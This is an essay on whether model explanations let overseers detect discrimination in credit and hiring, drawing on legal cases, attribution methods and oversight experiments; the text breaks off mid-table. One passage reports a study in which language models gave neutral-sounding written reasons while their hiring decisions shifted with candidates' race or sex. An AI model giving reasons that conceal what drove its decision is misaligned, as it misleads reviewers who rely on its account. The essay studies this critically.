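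In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the company Svea Ekonomi refused him. When he asked why, it first said it did not have to give reasons, and later said it had relied on a statistical score from another firm. Finland's Non-Discrimination Ombudsman investigated for more than a year.

AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* describes how the scoring system gave the man points for factors such as his sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence, based on how common bad credit records were among people like him. He had no record of missed payments, and nobody had looked at his income. Men got fewer points than women, and Finnish speakers fewer than Swedish speakers. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a native speaker of Swedish.

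In 2018 a tribunal ordered Svea Ekonomi to stop discriminating or face a €100,000 fine. Equinet's *Algorithms in credit scoring* reports that the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds at once. The tribunal also held that lenders may never use gender in credit decisions, and the Finnish financial regulator FIN-FSA (2020) reminded banks of this.

In this case, an explanation made up of a list of inputs and a counterfactual about one man was enough to show direct discrimination by sex, without any approval rates for men and women. Men did default more often, but the law does not accept that as a reason for treating them differently. Age was less clear-cut, because the tribunal thought lenders might be allowed to take it into account, mainly for young people. An overseer would need to know these legal rules as well as the model.

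Someone also has to check the explanation for discrimination. A review by FIN-FSA (2026) found that, eight years after the ruling, some lenders had not assessed whether the criteria in their scoring models complied with equality law, even though they were free to read those criteria.

Discrimination that comes from using sex as an input is the easiest kind to find in an explanation, but also the easiest for a lender to avoid, by removing sex from the model. American lenders already leave out race and gender to comply with the law. For most of their credit models, the harder question is whether the remaining inputs act as proxies for race or gender.

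### Recognising a proxy

The woman's explanation points to her career gap, but the reviewer must also know that women take most long career gaps to see that this may be sex discrimination. Half of the lender's 1,000 applicants are women, but women make up 200 of the 250 applicants with a gap. These numbers come from data about the applicants, not from the table or any explanation of it.

Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, make the same point in formal logic. Each of their explanations is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the decision, whatever the applicant's other details. In their example, based on German credit data, a model approves a man called Yahya. The explanation includes his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, that he is single and that he wants to buy a car, but not his sex. However, the dataset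 contains no women who were single and wanted a loan for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men.

Sonna and Grastien prove that if the background knowledge does not mention the protected characteristic, no input counts as a proxy for it. The result follows almost directly from their definitions, but those definitions describe the reviewer's position well. Yahya's explanation looks harmless to anyone who does not know who the other applicants are.

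However, their definition is too strict for most real proxies. Under it, an input is a proxy only if, in some context, it lets someone infer the protected characteristic with certainty. Fifty of the lender's applicants with career gaps are men, so a gap alone would not qualify.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, proposes a statistical test instead. Sharma, who works at the online lender Upstart, treats an input as a proxy if people with some value of it, or some range of values, belong to a protected group at a rate of at least T, where:

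T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how strongly the value must indicate membership of the group. A fixed cut-off would make proxies for small groups harder to find. To be 95 percent sure that someone belongs to a group, one needs a B of 19 if the group makes up half of all applicants, but 614 if it makes up 3 percent.

Among the lender's applicants, a career gap raises the odds of being a woman from 1:1 to 4:1, so its strength is 4. If the lender sets B at 3, T is 75 percent and the test flags career gaps, because 80 percent of applicants with one are women. If it sets B at 10, T is 91 percent and the test does not flag them. The lender has to choose B, and Sharma notes that regulators have offered no definite threshold. Credit scores also differ clearly between demographic groups, but practitioners have agreed to treat the scores as acceptable.

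Testing whether an input is a proxy for group membership doesn't require the model, only the input's value and the group for each applicant. An explanation adds information about how much the input matters to the model, which is useful because a strong proxy does little harm if the model barely uses it.

Sharma's test examines inputs one at a time, so it would miss inputs that reveal little separately but may together identify a group. Ferrara looks for such combinations in the explanations by training a second program to guess people's sex or ethnic origin from their Shapley values. If the program guesses better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model does not treat the groups equally. For the points table, a program could guess "woman" whenever the contribution of the career gap is −30 and "man" otherwise. It would be right about 200 women and 450 men, or 65 percent of applicants,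 compared with 50 percent by chance.

Developers can also average the contributions for each group to see where a disparity comes from, as *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) describes. The career-gap line lowers women's scores by an average of 16 points (40 × 200/500) and men's by 4. If incomes and debts are similar for both sexes, the line accounts for the whole difference in average scores.

These methods are the strongest support for premise 4, because they use explanations to find proxies that nobody suspected. But they require many explanations and a record of each person's group, so they suit an auditor rather than a reviewer with one file. They also detect more than discrimination. If men in the data earn more than women, a model that uses only income will fail Ferrara's test, although lenders have an obvious reason to consider income.

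### Why removing the protected input is not enough

Some researchers have treated the absence of a protected characteristic from an explanation as a sign of fairness. Jain and colleagues propose that a model gives different groups equal results, a standard called *demographic parity*, if the Shapley value of the protected input is close to zero. They tested this on COMPAS by training a substitute model to imitate its scores, with race as one input. The average size of race's contribution was 0.05, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race at random. This shows that race helped predict the scores, but not that COMPAS itself used it.

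A zero contribution from sex doesn't imply equal results for women and men. In the points table, sex contributes nothing, yet the lender approves 48 percent of women and 72 percent of men. Deck and colleagues reject the inference for this reason, and add that a zero contribution isn't necessary for equal results either. If the lender gave women with a career gap 10 extra points, some of them would reach 50. Sex would then contribute to the scores and the disparity would shrink, although men with the same files would have good reason to complain.

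Removing sex from a model's inputs does not prevent discrimination, because other inputs carry the same information. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the examples of a name on a CV and a person's browsing history. Sonna and Grastien show that removing a protected characteristic from a model's rules may change very little. Their data include no single women who want a car, so a rule that approves single men who want a car makes the same decision about every applicant as a rule that approves single people who want a car. Their starting definition counts a decision as biased if changing the applicant's sex would change it, so it classes only the rule for single men as biased.

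Leaving sex out of a model can even put one sex at a disadvantage. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examines 79,251 loans that an American online platform made in 2019 using a model without race or gender. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should be about equally profitable. But loans to women earned 9.1 percent a year and loans to men 8.3 percent, which suggests that women paid too much for the risk they posed.

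The platform did not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own model on the same inputs. The model slightly overestimated women's risk of default, and adding gender and race to the inputs corrected this. The researchers estimate that adding both would raise the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points. It would also lower the rate for Black applicants by 3 points, because the original model had underestimated their risk. American lending law does not allow a model that uses these inputs.

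An explanation of one of these decisions might have accurately listed income and debts without revealing the problem. The model went wrong because it left something out, and an explanation covers only what a model used. Coots and colleagues had all the platform's inputs and still could not tell why men and women with similar files repaid at different rates.

If a lender stops recording sex, disparities also become harder to measure. Federal law bars American lenders from collecting such data for most loans other than mortgages, so the platform had estimated gender from first names and ethnic origin from surnames and addresses. Mistakes in these estimates tend to make disparities look smaller. Suppose a program that guesses sex from names is wrong about 10 percent of the lender's women and 10 percent of its men, regardless of whether they have a career gap. The approval rate would be 0.9 ×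 48 + 0.1 × 72 = 50.4 percent among applicants it labels as women and 69.6 percent among those it labels as men. The measured gap would shrink from 24 points to about 19. Coots and colleagues accept that their figures may be too low for this reason.

The law can treat collecting protected information, such as an applicant's gender, differently from using it. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Hardoon, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, simulated three kinds of law, under which lenders may use gender in the model, may collect it but not use it in the model, or may not collect it. A summary by Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, concludes that collecting protected information may reduce discrimination and increase profits. A lender that is allowed to record gender can compare approval rates by gender, even if it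 may not use gender in its model.

### When someone already suspects a proxy

Defenders of explanation can accept most of this and reply that explanations are for people who know the field, already suspect a problem, and need to know where to look. A Dutch case supports them, though it also shows how long it can take for anyone to become suspicious.

From 2012 to 2023 the Dutch education agency DUO looked for students who claimed a grant for living away from home but lived with their parents. It used a simple rule to decide whom to investigate. According to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), the rule had only three inputs: the type of education, the student's age, and the distance between the student's address and the parents'. Vocational students, younger students and those whose address was near their parents' got higher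 risk scores. The rule scored more than 350,000 students, and its indirect discrimination against those with a non-European migration background went unnoticed for over ten years.

After people raised concerns, DUO asked the national statistics office for figures on students' origins. The figures showed that vocational students and students who lived within 10 kilometres of their parents were more likely to have a non-European background. Younger students were generally less likely to have one, so the age criterion may have slightly favoured the group that the rule as a whole disadvantaged. In 2024 the education minister apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

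The readable rule made this investigation much easier. With four types of education, five age bands and eight distance bands, there were only 160 combinations to check, and the investigators knew which statistics they needed. They could not have drawn up such a list for a model with hundreds of inputs. But the rule had been just as readable in 2012, so its readability apparently did little to make people suspicious, although it helped them confirm a suspicion they already had.

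Developers who know which inputs cause a disparity may still not know how to reduce it. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested free tools and tools from seven technology companies on credit models. The companies listed the ten inputs that contributed most to disparities, and two of the proposed remedies were to drop the worst of these. Dropping them made the models significantly less accurate without significantly improving fairness. Programs that searched automatically for models with both high accuracy and small disparities did better.

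The study tested mechanical use of the lists, so a developer who understood why an input mattered might do better than the companies' recommendations. Still, the study is evidence against the assumption that the remedy for a disparity is obvious once people have found its source.

### Whether the disadvantage is justified

Suppose the overseer has all of this information, and knows that the table takes off 40 points for a career gap and that 80 percent of the people who lose those points are women. In 2012, the EU's highest court found indirect discrimination on similar figures in a case about part-time workers' pensions in Spain, where more than 80 percent of part-time workers were women. But such a disadvantage is lawful if the rule is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. According to Coots and colleagues, American courts that have heard disparate-impact claims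 about lending have accepted only one kind of justification, that the practice relates to creditworthiness.

The lender would therefore have to show that career gaps predict default. It cannot show this from the loans it made using the table, because none of them went to anyone with a gap, and training a new model on those loans would not help.

The lender could look at loans from before it adopted the table, or at other lenders' records. It could also approve some applicants with gaps at random and see how many default. If 5 percent of borrowers without gaps default and 10 percent of those with gaps do, the lender would need about 430 loans in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, and about 43 of the borrowers with gaps would default. Many lenders would not want to pay for that experiment, but an explanation of the table cannot provide the same evidence.

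Even if career gaps predict default, the rule may not be necessary, since time in a current job might predict default equally well and exclude fewer women. The lender would have to build and test another model to find out.

The points table does show the overseer what to ask. Someone with a high income, high debt and no career gap scores exactly 50 and gets a loan, while nobody with a gap gets one. So the lender treats a career gap as worse than high debt. A list of approvals might have suggested this, but the table makes it certain. The overseer can ask the lender why, but the lender does not have the repayment records it would need to answer.

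## Whether explanations are true to the model

The lender can explain a decision made with its points table without error, because the explanation consists of the same points that decided the case. If the lender replaces the table with a neural network that has a million weights, nobody can tell from the weights why an applicant was refused. A separate program then has to produce the explanations, and it may get them wrong. A loan officer given a wrong explanation may look for discrimination in the wrong place, even if the officer knows the law and the applicants well.

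### How errors get in

LIME and the usual programs for Shapley values run many artificial cases through the model and summarise the results. LIME's summary is a weighted sum, so it can only approximate a model that isn't itself a weighted sum. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) measured how well LIME fit a random forest trained on American census data from 1994 to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Across explanations for 120 people, the weighted sum accounted for a median of about 55 percent of the variation in the model's output around each person, and for less than half in a fifth of the explanations.

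Random sampling adds another error. LIME draws its artificial files at random, so a second run on the same person gives different numbers. Programs that compute Shapley values usually sample too, because 30 inputs have over a billion combinations. Longer runs reduce this error, but they do not make the weighted sum fit better. Some of the artificial files also describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. The training data included no such person, so the model's output for that file means little, but it still affects the explanation.

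Explanations can also differ without any of them being wrong. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of these differences to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means to leave an input out. That choice can determine whether sex appears in an explanation. Suppose the lender goes back to its points table, and its software stores each applicant's sex although the table ignores it. To calculate Shapley values, a program needs the average score when only some of an applicant's details are fixed. It can let the other details vary as they do among all applicants, in which case sex contributes nothing. Or it can let them vary as they do among applicants who share the fixed details. Fixing the applicant's sex as female then lowers the expected score, because 40 percent of women lose 40 points for a career gap and only 10 percent of men do. The expected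 deduction is 10 points when sex is not fixed and 16 for a woman.

For a woman with a gap, the program averages the effect of learning her sex before and after learning about the gap:

½ × (−16 + 10) + ½ × (−40 + 40) = −3

Sex now contributes −3 points and the career gap −27 instead of −30. Both calculations are correct, but only the one that gives sex no contribution is faithful to the table. The other reflects a fact about the applicants and might even help an overseer find the proxy, but anyone who read it as a description of the table would wrongly accuse the lender of direct discrimination.

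### Conflicting and unstable explanations

People who use these methods at work often encounter such conflicts. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One recalled a loan refusal where one method showed a bankruptcy weighing towards refusal and another showed it weighing against.

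Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on models they had trained. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants, meaning that inputs ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on German credit data, which had twenty inputs. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, so explanations tended to conflict most where people were least able to check them against the model. The researchers also showed conflicting explanations to data scientists and academics, who in 86 percent of their answers either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they had no way to choose.

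These results are from 2022, but the two most popular methods still disagree. On a credit-risk model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), LIME and Shapley values agreed on eight of the ten most important inputs but ranked them differently. LIME ranked owning a home first, while Shapley values ranked it eleventh. Either list gives a rough idea of which inputs affect the model's output most. But an American lender has to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and usually gives no more than four, so the order matters.

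Explanations can also change when the decision does not. Patel kept the random forest fixed but rounded people's ages before the model received them, in the coarsest version to one of three values. Organisations often group ages like this for reasons unrelated to explanations. When the three age groups were equally wide, the prediction changed for 5.8 percent of people. For 94 percent, the prediction stayed the same but the Shapley value for age changed by more than it normally would between runs. The ranking of inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same, so a short list of reasons was much more stable than the numbers attached to them. Patel notes that rounding gave the model different information, so part of the change may be a correct response. LIME's values for age mostly changed no more than they did between two runs on the original data, but they vary so much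 between runs that this is weak evidence of stability.

Explanations can also change when a model is retrained. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry nearly the same information, a lender that trains its model twice from different random starting points may get two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on income and the other on the debt ratio. A ranking of inputs that stays the same for both models is therefore false of one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once when inputs are correlated in this way. In the paper's survey, explanations were unstable on 68 percent of 77 public datasets.

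Caraker and colleagues conclude that audits that use Shapley values to look for proxies are unreliable when inputs are correlated. This seems too strong for an auditor who examines the one model a lender is using, because the ranking of inputs may describe that model correctly. The conclusion does apply to an auditor who clears a model in March and assumes the findings still hold after the lender retrains it in June. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over 25 or more models and reporting ties. The average is stable, but it describes a family of models instead of the one the lender used to refuse an applicant.

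Errors and instability are not the only danger, since an organisation can also make its explanations conceal a discriminatory basis.

### What contributions cannot reveal

Better software will not remove all of these problems. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit for methods with two attractive properties. A method is *complete* if the contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average score. It is *linear* if, whenever a model's score is the sum of a separate amount for each input, an input's contribution depends only on its own amount. Shapley values have both properties.

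The theorem also requires that the question concern a range of values around the applicant's own, such as one to three years in the current job, and that some of the applicants used for comparison lie outside that range. In addition, the model must come from a family flexible enough to behave in any chosen way inside the range and differently outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but points tables do not.

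Suppose someone wants to use the contributions to tell whether a score would rise or fall if an input increased. Let specificity be the chance of recognising a model in which it rises, and sensitivity the chance of recognising one in which it falls, each for the hardest model of its kind. The theorem states that, for any way of reading the contributions:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin does equally well, since it is right half the time in both cases.

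An explanation of an applicant's score may not show how the score would change if the applicant's circumstances did. For example, a lender scores applicants only on how long they have been in their job, which is two years for half of them and ten for the other half. Two networks both give 40 points for two years and 60 for ten. The average score is 50 in both, so an explanation that compares scores with the average gives two years in the job a contribution of −10 in both. But one network would give 45 points for three years, and the other 35, so an applicant can't tell from the −10 whether to wait a year before reapplying.

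The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, not that lenders use them. To see how much this matters in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of five ordinary tabular datasets, one of them on credit approvals. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. Shapley values were about as accurate as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some other simple methods did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

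Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a similarly pessimistic conclusion about other kinds of explanation. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions about other people that the decision alone does not. If the recipient knows only that the model is a decision tree of unknown depth, the Shapley values for one applicant rule out no such pattern, and neither does a counterfactual that only names some file the model would approve. Both become informative if the recipient also knows a limit on the tree's depth. The same problem arises even for a model that adds up a separate curve for each input, if the curves can be arbitrarily jagged.

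An uninformative explanation in this sense can still be true. If the lender reruns a woman's file without the career gap and the network approves it, she has learned a fact about the network. The EU's highest court suggested this kind of explanation in the Austrian credit case, and it may be enough for her to challenge her own refusal. But neither she nor an overseer can learn from it how the network treats career gaps in other files.

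An auditor who can run the model can test directly whether it uses an input. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the inputs many times at random and recording whether the output changes. If a tenth of the possible changes would reveal that the model uses an input, 22 attempts have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90). The number of attempts needed grows quickly when several inputs have to change together. For ten inputs and a model whose output changes gradually, they estimate about 20,000 runs. At Patel's settings, a single set of Shapley values took 60,000 runs and about two and a half seconds, so an outside auditor is more likely to be limited by permission to run the model than by computing time.

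### Using a readable model instead

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, arguing that organisations should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable by design. In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Leonelli (2026) summarises the case against post-hoc explanations, which is that they are unstable and often unfaithful, and offer no formal guarantee of accountability. If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, the lender could make its decisions with the explanation and discard the model. If it matches in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and the loan officer does not know which cases those are.

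For tabular data, the pneumonia research suggests that how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, if any, depends on which one is chosen. In the 1990s, logistic regression was clearly less accurate than neural networks, but a later readable model by Caruana and colleagues slightly outperformed the less readable models it was compared with. This is one medical problem, and the results might differ on a lender's data. But a lender can test the usual argument for complex models, that they predict better, by training both kinds and comparing them on old loans, so it has little excuse for assuming that the readable one would be worse.

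The disadvantage is likely to be greater for text and images, which have no short list of meaningful inputs to put in a table. A readable model can still discriminate, as the Dutch student-grant rule did for over a decade with only three inputs. Rudin's proposal removes the risk that an explanation misdescribes the model, but discrimination can be difficult to recognise even when the explanation is accurate.

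### How simplicity can hurt a disadvantaged group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) argue in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can itself harm a disadvantaged group. In their mathematical model, merit depends on an applicant's characteristics but not on group membership, and fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the characteristics associated with high merit. Simplifying, for instance by dropping an input or using a short decision tree, means treating applicants who differ in some relevant characteristic as alike and giving them all their average score.

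Suppose a lender has 100 male and 100 female applicants and enough money for 120 loans. Eighty of the men and 40 of the women have a secure job. People with a secure job repay 95 percent of the time and the others 75 percent, whatever their sex. To keep its model simple, the lender leaves out job security, so everyone gets the same score of 87 percent and the lender picks borrowers at random.

| How the lender chooses 120 borrowers | Expected to repay | Women among them |
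|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring job security | 87% | 60 |
| Men first, ignoring job security | 90% | 20 |
| Women with secure jobs first, the rest at random | 88% | 70 |
| Everyone with a secure job | 95% | 40 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every simple rule, there is a more complex one that is more accurate and gives the disadvantaged group a larger share. In this example, lending to women with secure jobs first is such a rule. They also prove that simplification creates an incentive to use group membership. When the lender knows who has a secure job, knowing an applicant's sex doesn't improve its predictions of repayment. Once it ignores job security, sex does help predict repayment, because 91 percent of men repay and 83 percent of women do. The lender then loses less money if it puts men first, but it makes 20 loans to women instead of 60.

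The first result supports complex models less than it seems to. The rule that beats the simple one favors women with secure jobs over men with equally secure jobs, which lending law in the United States and Finland prohibits. Ranking everyone by job security uses all the relevant information and ignores sex, but it gives women fewer loans than picking at random. The theorem shows that a better rule exists but doesn't show that the most complex model is the fairest.

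The incentive seems to me the more serious problem. A lender that is not allowed to use sex still has a reason to look for inputs that correlate with it. A career gap could enter a points table this way, as a substitute for facts about job security that the lender never recorded. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr on American "ban-the-box" rules, which stop employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the rules took effect, and one interpretation is that employers who could no longer see a record relied more on race.

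The theorems cover only models that merge applicants into groups by fixing some inputs and ignoring the others. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge that other kinds of simplicity may behave differently. It is not clear that the theorems apply to a model like Caruana's, which keeps every input and gives each a readable curve. For legislators, the safer inference is that limiting the number of inputs is a riskier way to make models readable than limiting how the inputs combine.

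### Language models that screen applicants

Leonelli accepts much of Rudin's criticism but thinks that language models have made the remedy impossible in many areas, since nobody can replace one with a decision tree. That is true for an employer that wants software to read ten thousand CVs, but less so for a lender that already has income, debts and employment dates in separate fields. Leonelli proposes using a language model to extract facts from documents and a readable probabilistic model to draw conclusions from them. The design has not been tried yet, and Leonelli calls the translation from text into facts its most uncertain part. If the language model misread some groups' documents more often than others', conclusions about those groups would more often be based on wrong facts, even if the probabilistic model worked correctly.

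Language models can write out their reasons before they answer, which seems to offer a way around the problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such reasons reveal discrimination in hiring. They gave models real CVs from the information technology sector and changed only the details that signalled race or sex, mainly the name. The models decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview, and every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate.

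The models showed almost no bias when the prompts were short and simple. The researchers then added details that an employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Rejecting white or male candidates because of their race or sex is also direct discrimination, though the direction of the bias may surprise people who expect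 models to repeat historical prejudice.

The models' written reasons did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They looked most closely at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the demographic signal changed. The reasoning for these decisions never acknowledged the signal and gave neutral-sounding grounds instead. A human reviewer who read only these reasons would have had nothing to object to. The researchers found the bias by testing outcomes, which required no understanding of the models.

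The models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The tests also left out detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two sexes. But an employer cannot take a model's neutral reasons as evidence of a neutral decision unless it has tested that model with the prompts it uses.

Karvonen and Marks had more success with the models' internal activity. Inside a language model, each piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, v. Using a separate set of invented cases, the researchers compared the average numbers for texts about, say, Black and white people, and the difference gave them a direction, u, associated with race. They then adjusted the numbers while the model was reading a CV:

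v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

The term ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far the text lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about white people average 3 on this scale and texts about Black people average 1, the adjustment sets every text to 2. The researchers did the same for gender.

In the four open models they adjusted, the gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method also worked when the CV had no name and the only clue was membership of an alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, or Emory University. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

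This is good evidence that research into how models work can reduce discrimination, but in a different way from the one described in premises 4 and 5. Engineers found one pattern in a model's internal activity, neutralised it, and confirmed by counting interviews that the gap had closed, without any reviewer learning why the model had rejected a candidate.

The adjustment also requires access to the model's internal activity, which an employer renting a commercial model usually lacks. Such an employer can still test the model by changing the names on a few hundred CVs and counting the invitations.

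## What people do when they are shown explanations

An employer can find bias by counting invitations, without anyone reading the model's reasons. The argument for interpretable models relies on a reviewer who reads an explanation, recognises discrimination and overrides the output. Premise 5 is that someone who recognises discrimination will correct it. Researchers can test this by giving people recommendations from a biased model, showing only some of them explanations, and comparing their decisions.

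### Overriding more and overriding better

A reviewer who starts to override more often may have become better at spotting wrong outputs, or only more suspicious. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two changes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using the theory to study oversight. The paper distinguishes *sensitivity*, how well people detect errors, from *response bias*, how readily they report one given the same evidence.

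Let H be the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer overrides (the hit rate), and F the share of right outputs that the reviewer overrides (the false alarm rate). Sensitivity is then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who overrides at random has the same H and F, and a d′ of 0. A second formula gives the reviewer's threshold:

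c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The lower c is, the less evidence the reviewer needs before overriding.

Suppose a loan officer overrides 70 percent of a model's wrong outputs and 30 percent of its right ones. The officer's sensitivity (d′) is about 1.05 and bias (c) is 0. After the lender adds explanations, the officer overrides 80 percent of wrong outputs and 42 percent of right ones, so d′ is about 1.04 and c is −0.32. The officer now catches more errors but is no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. If 100 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong, the officer overrides 10 more wrong outputs than before and 108 more right ones.

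That may be a good trade if wrongly refusing a loan does far more harm than wrongly granting one. But the lender could have made the same trade by telling its officers to be more lenient, without showing them explanations.

The calculation assumes that someone knows which outputs are wrong. Langer and colleagues point out that people must choose a standard of fairness before they can identify unfair outputs. The lender's points table makes no mistakes in refusing everyone with a long career gap if the standard is that equal files should get equal answers, but many of those refusals may be wrong if the standard is that no rule should put women at an unjustified disadvantage.

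*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) describes a legal version of this problem. A company that sells a hiring system might use minimum selection rates for minority groups as its own test of unfairness, and it is unclear whether the employer's reviewers would have to use the same test. The paper concludes that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has affected a review. Experimenters have an easier task because they can set the right answers or the measure of fairness in advance.

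### Professionals who knew about the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment on discrimination, from the European Commission's research centre. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which represented work. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, which represented borrowing. The researchers used the results to train "generic" models, which predicted who would do well from gender, nationality and other details, and "fair" models, which left out gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

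Then 1,411 professionals in hiring and banking, from the same two countries, each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI system, a third had the fair one and a third had the generic one. Those with a system saw an overall grade for each applicant and a grade for each characteristic. For example, a man might have two pluses beside his gender and a woman two minuses. The researchers also told users of the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

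These professionals had the knowledge a reviewer would need to recognise direct discrimination, yet they followed the generic system as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals who worked without AI favoured women when other characteristics were equal. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the generic one favoured men. The generic system also made professionals less likely to choose Italians.

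The reviewers in Gaudeul and colleagues' study followed the system's advice only weakly. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to disregard a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. But over thousands of choices, a weak influence that always favours the same sex can still determine which sex is chosen more often. A low rate of agreement with a system therefore does not prove that its reviewers have neutralised its bias.

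The professionals also had a reason to follow the generic system. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by always following either system than they did by choosing for themselves. A bank's employees may face the same conflict. In later interviews with 13 participants, people described their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. These reviewers lack the intention to reduce the risk, which is one of the conditions for effective oversight, and a clearer explanation would not give it to them.

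Reviewers in the experiment did not resist a discriminatory system even though they were shown explanations. However, everyone who received recommendations also received explanations, so the results do not show whether the explanations strengthened the system's influence, weakened it or had no effect.

Reviewers were also biased themselves. Sixty percent said they preferred German applicants, and in each country people tended to favour their compatriots. The fair system reduced the difference in how they treated men and women but not the difference by nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that reviewers relied on the AI selectively, accepting its advice when it fitted what they already believed, as earlier research had suggested people do. Their regressions support a more modest claim, that the reviewers' biases added to the system's. Reviewers' stated preferences influenced their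 choices about as much with either system as without one, so there is little sign in these figures that the system made their biases stronger.

### When explanations increase agreement

To isolate the effect of explanations, an experiment needs a group that gets the same recommendations without them. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. In the study, 350 Americans recruited online judged whether applicants for small loans would repay on time. The loans were real, but the researchers invented each applicant's gender and arranged the data so that women repaid late more often, to imitate a biased history.

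In one version of the experiment, participants could see each applicant's gender, and the model used it directly. In another, participants saw the applicant's university instead, and the model used that. Some of the universities were women's colleges. Each participant judged ten applicants, five of them women. The model predicted that three of the five men and two of the five women would repay on time, so its approval rate for women was 67 percent of its rate for men.

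Some participants also saw a bar chart of how far each detail had pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". The model was a logistic regression, so the bars were calculated directly from its weights, without approximation. The experiment is therefore also relevant to models that are interpretable by design.

After participants had judged ten applicants, the researchers told them all that the model had failed the 80 percent rule of thumb that American regulators use for hiring. They also told some participants in the university version which colleges were mostly for women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows how each step changed the ratio of women's to men's approval rates in participants' decisions. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

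| Change | Model uses gender | Model uses university |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | −0.13* | −0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias, without explanations | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| Disclosing the bias and the women's colleges, without explanations | | +0.06 |
| Disclosing the bias, with explanations | +0.09 | +0.10* |
| Disclosing the bias and the women's colleges, with explanations | | +0.16* |
| Explanations and all disclosures, compared with neither | +0.01 | +0.03 |

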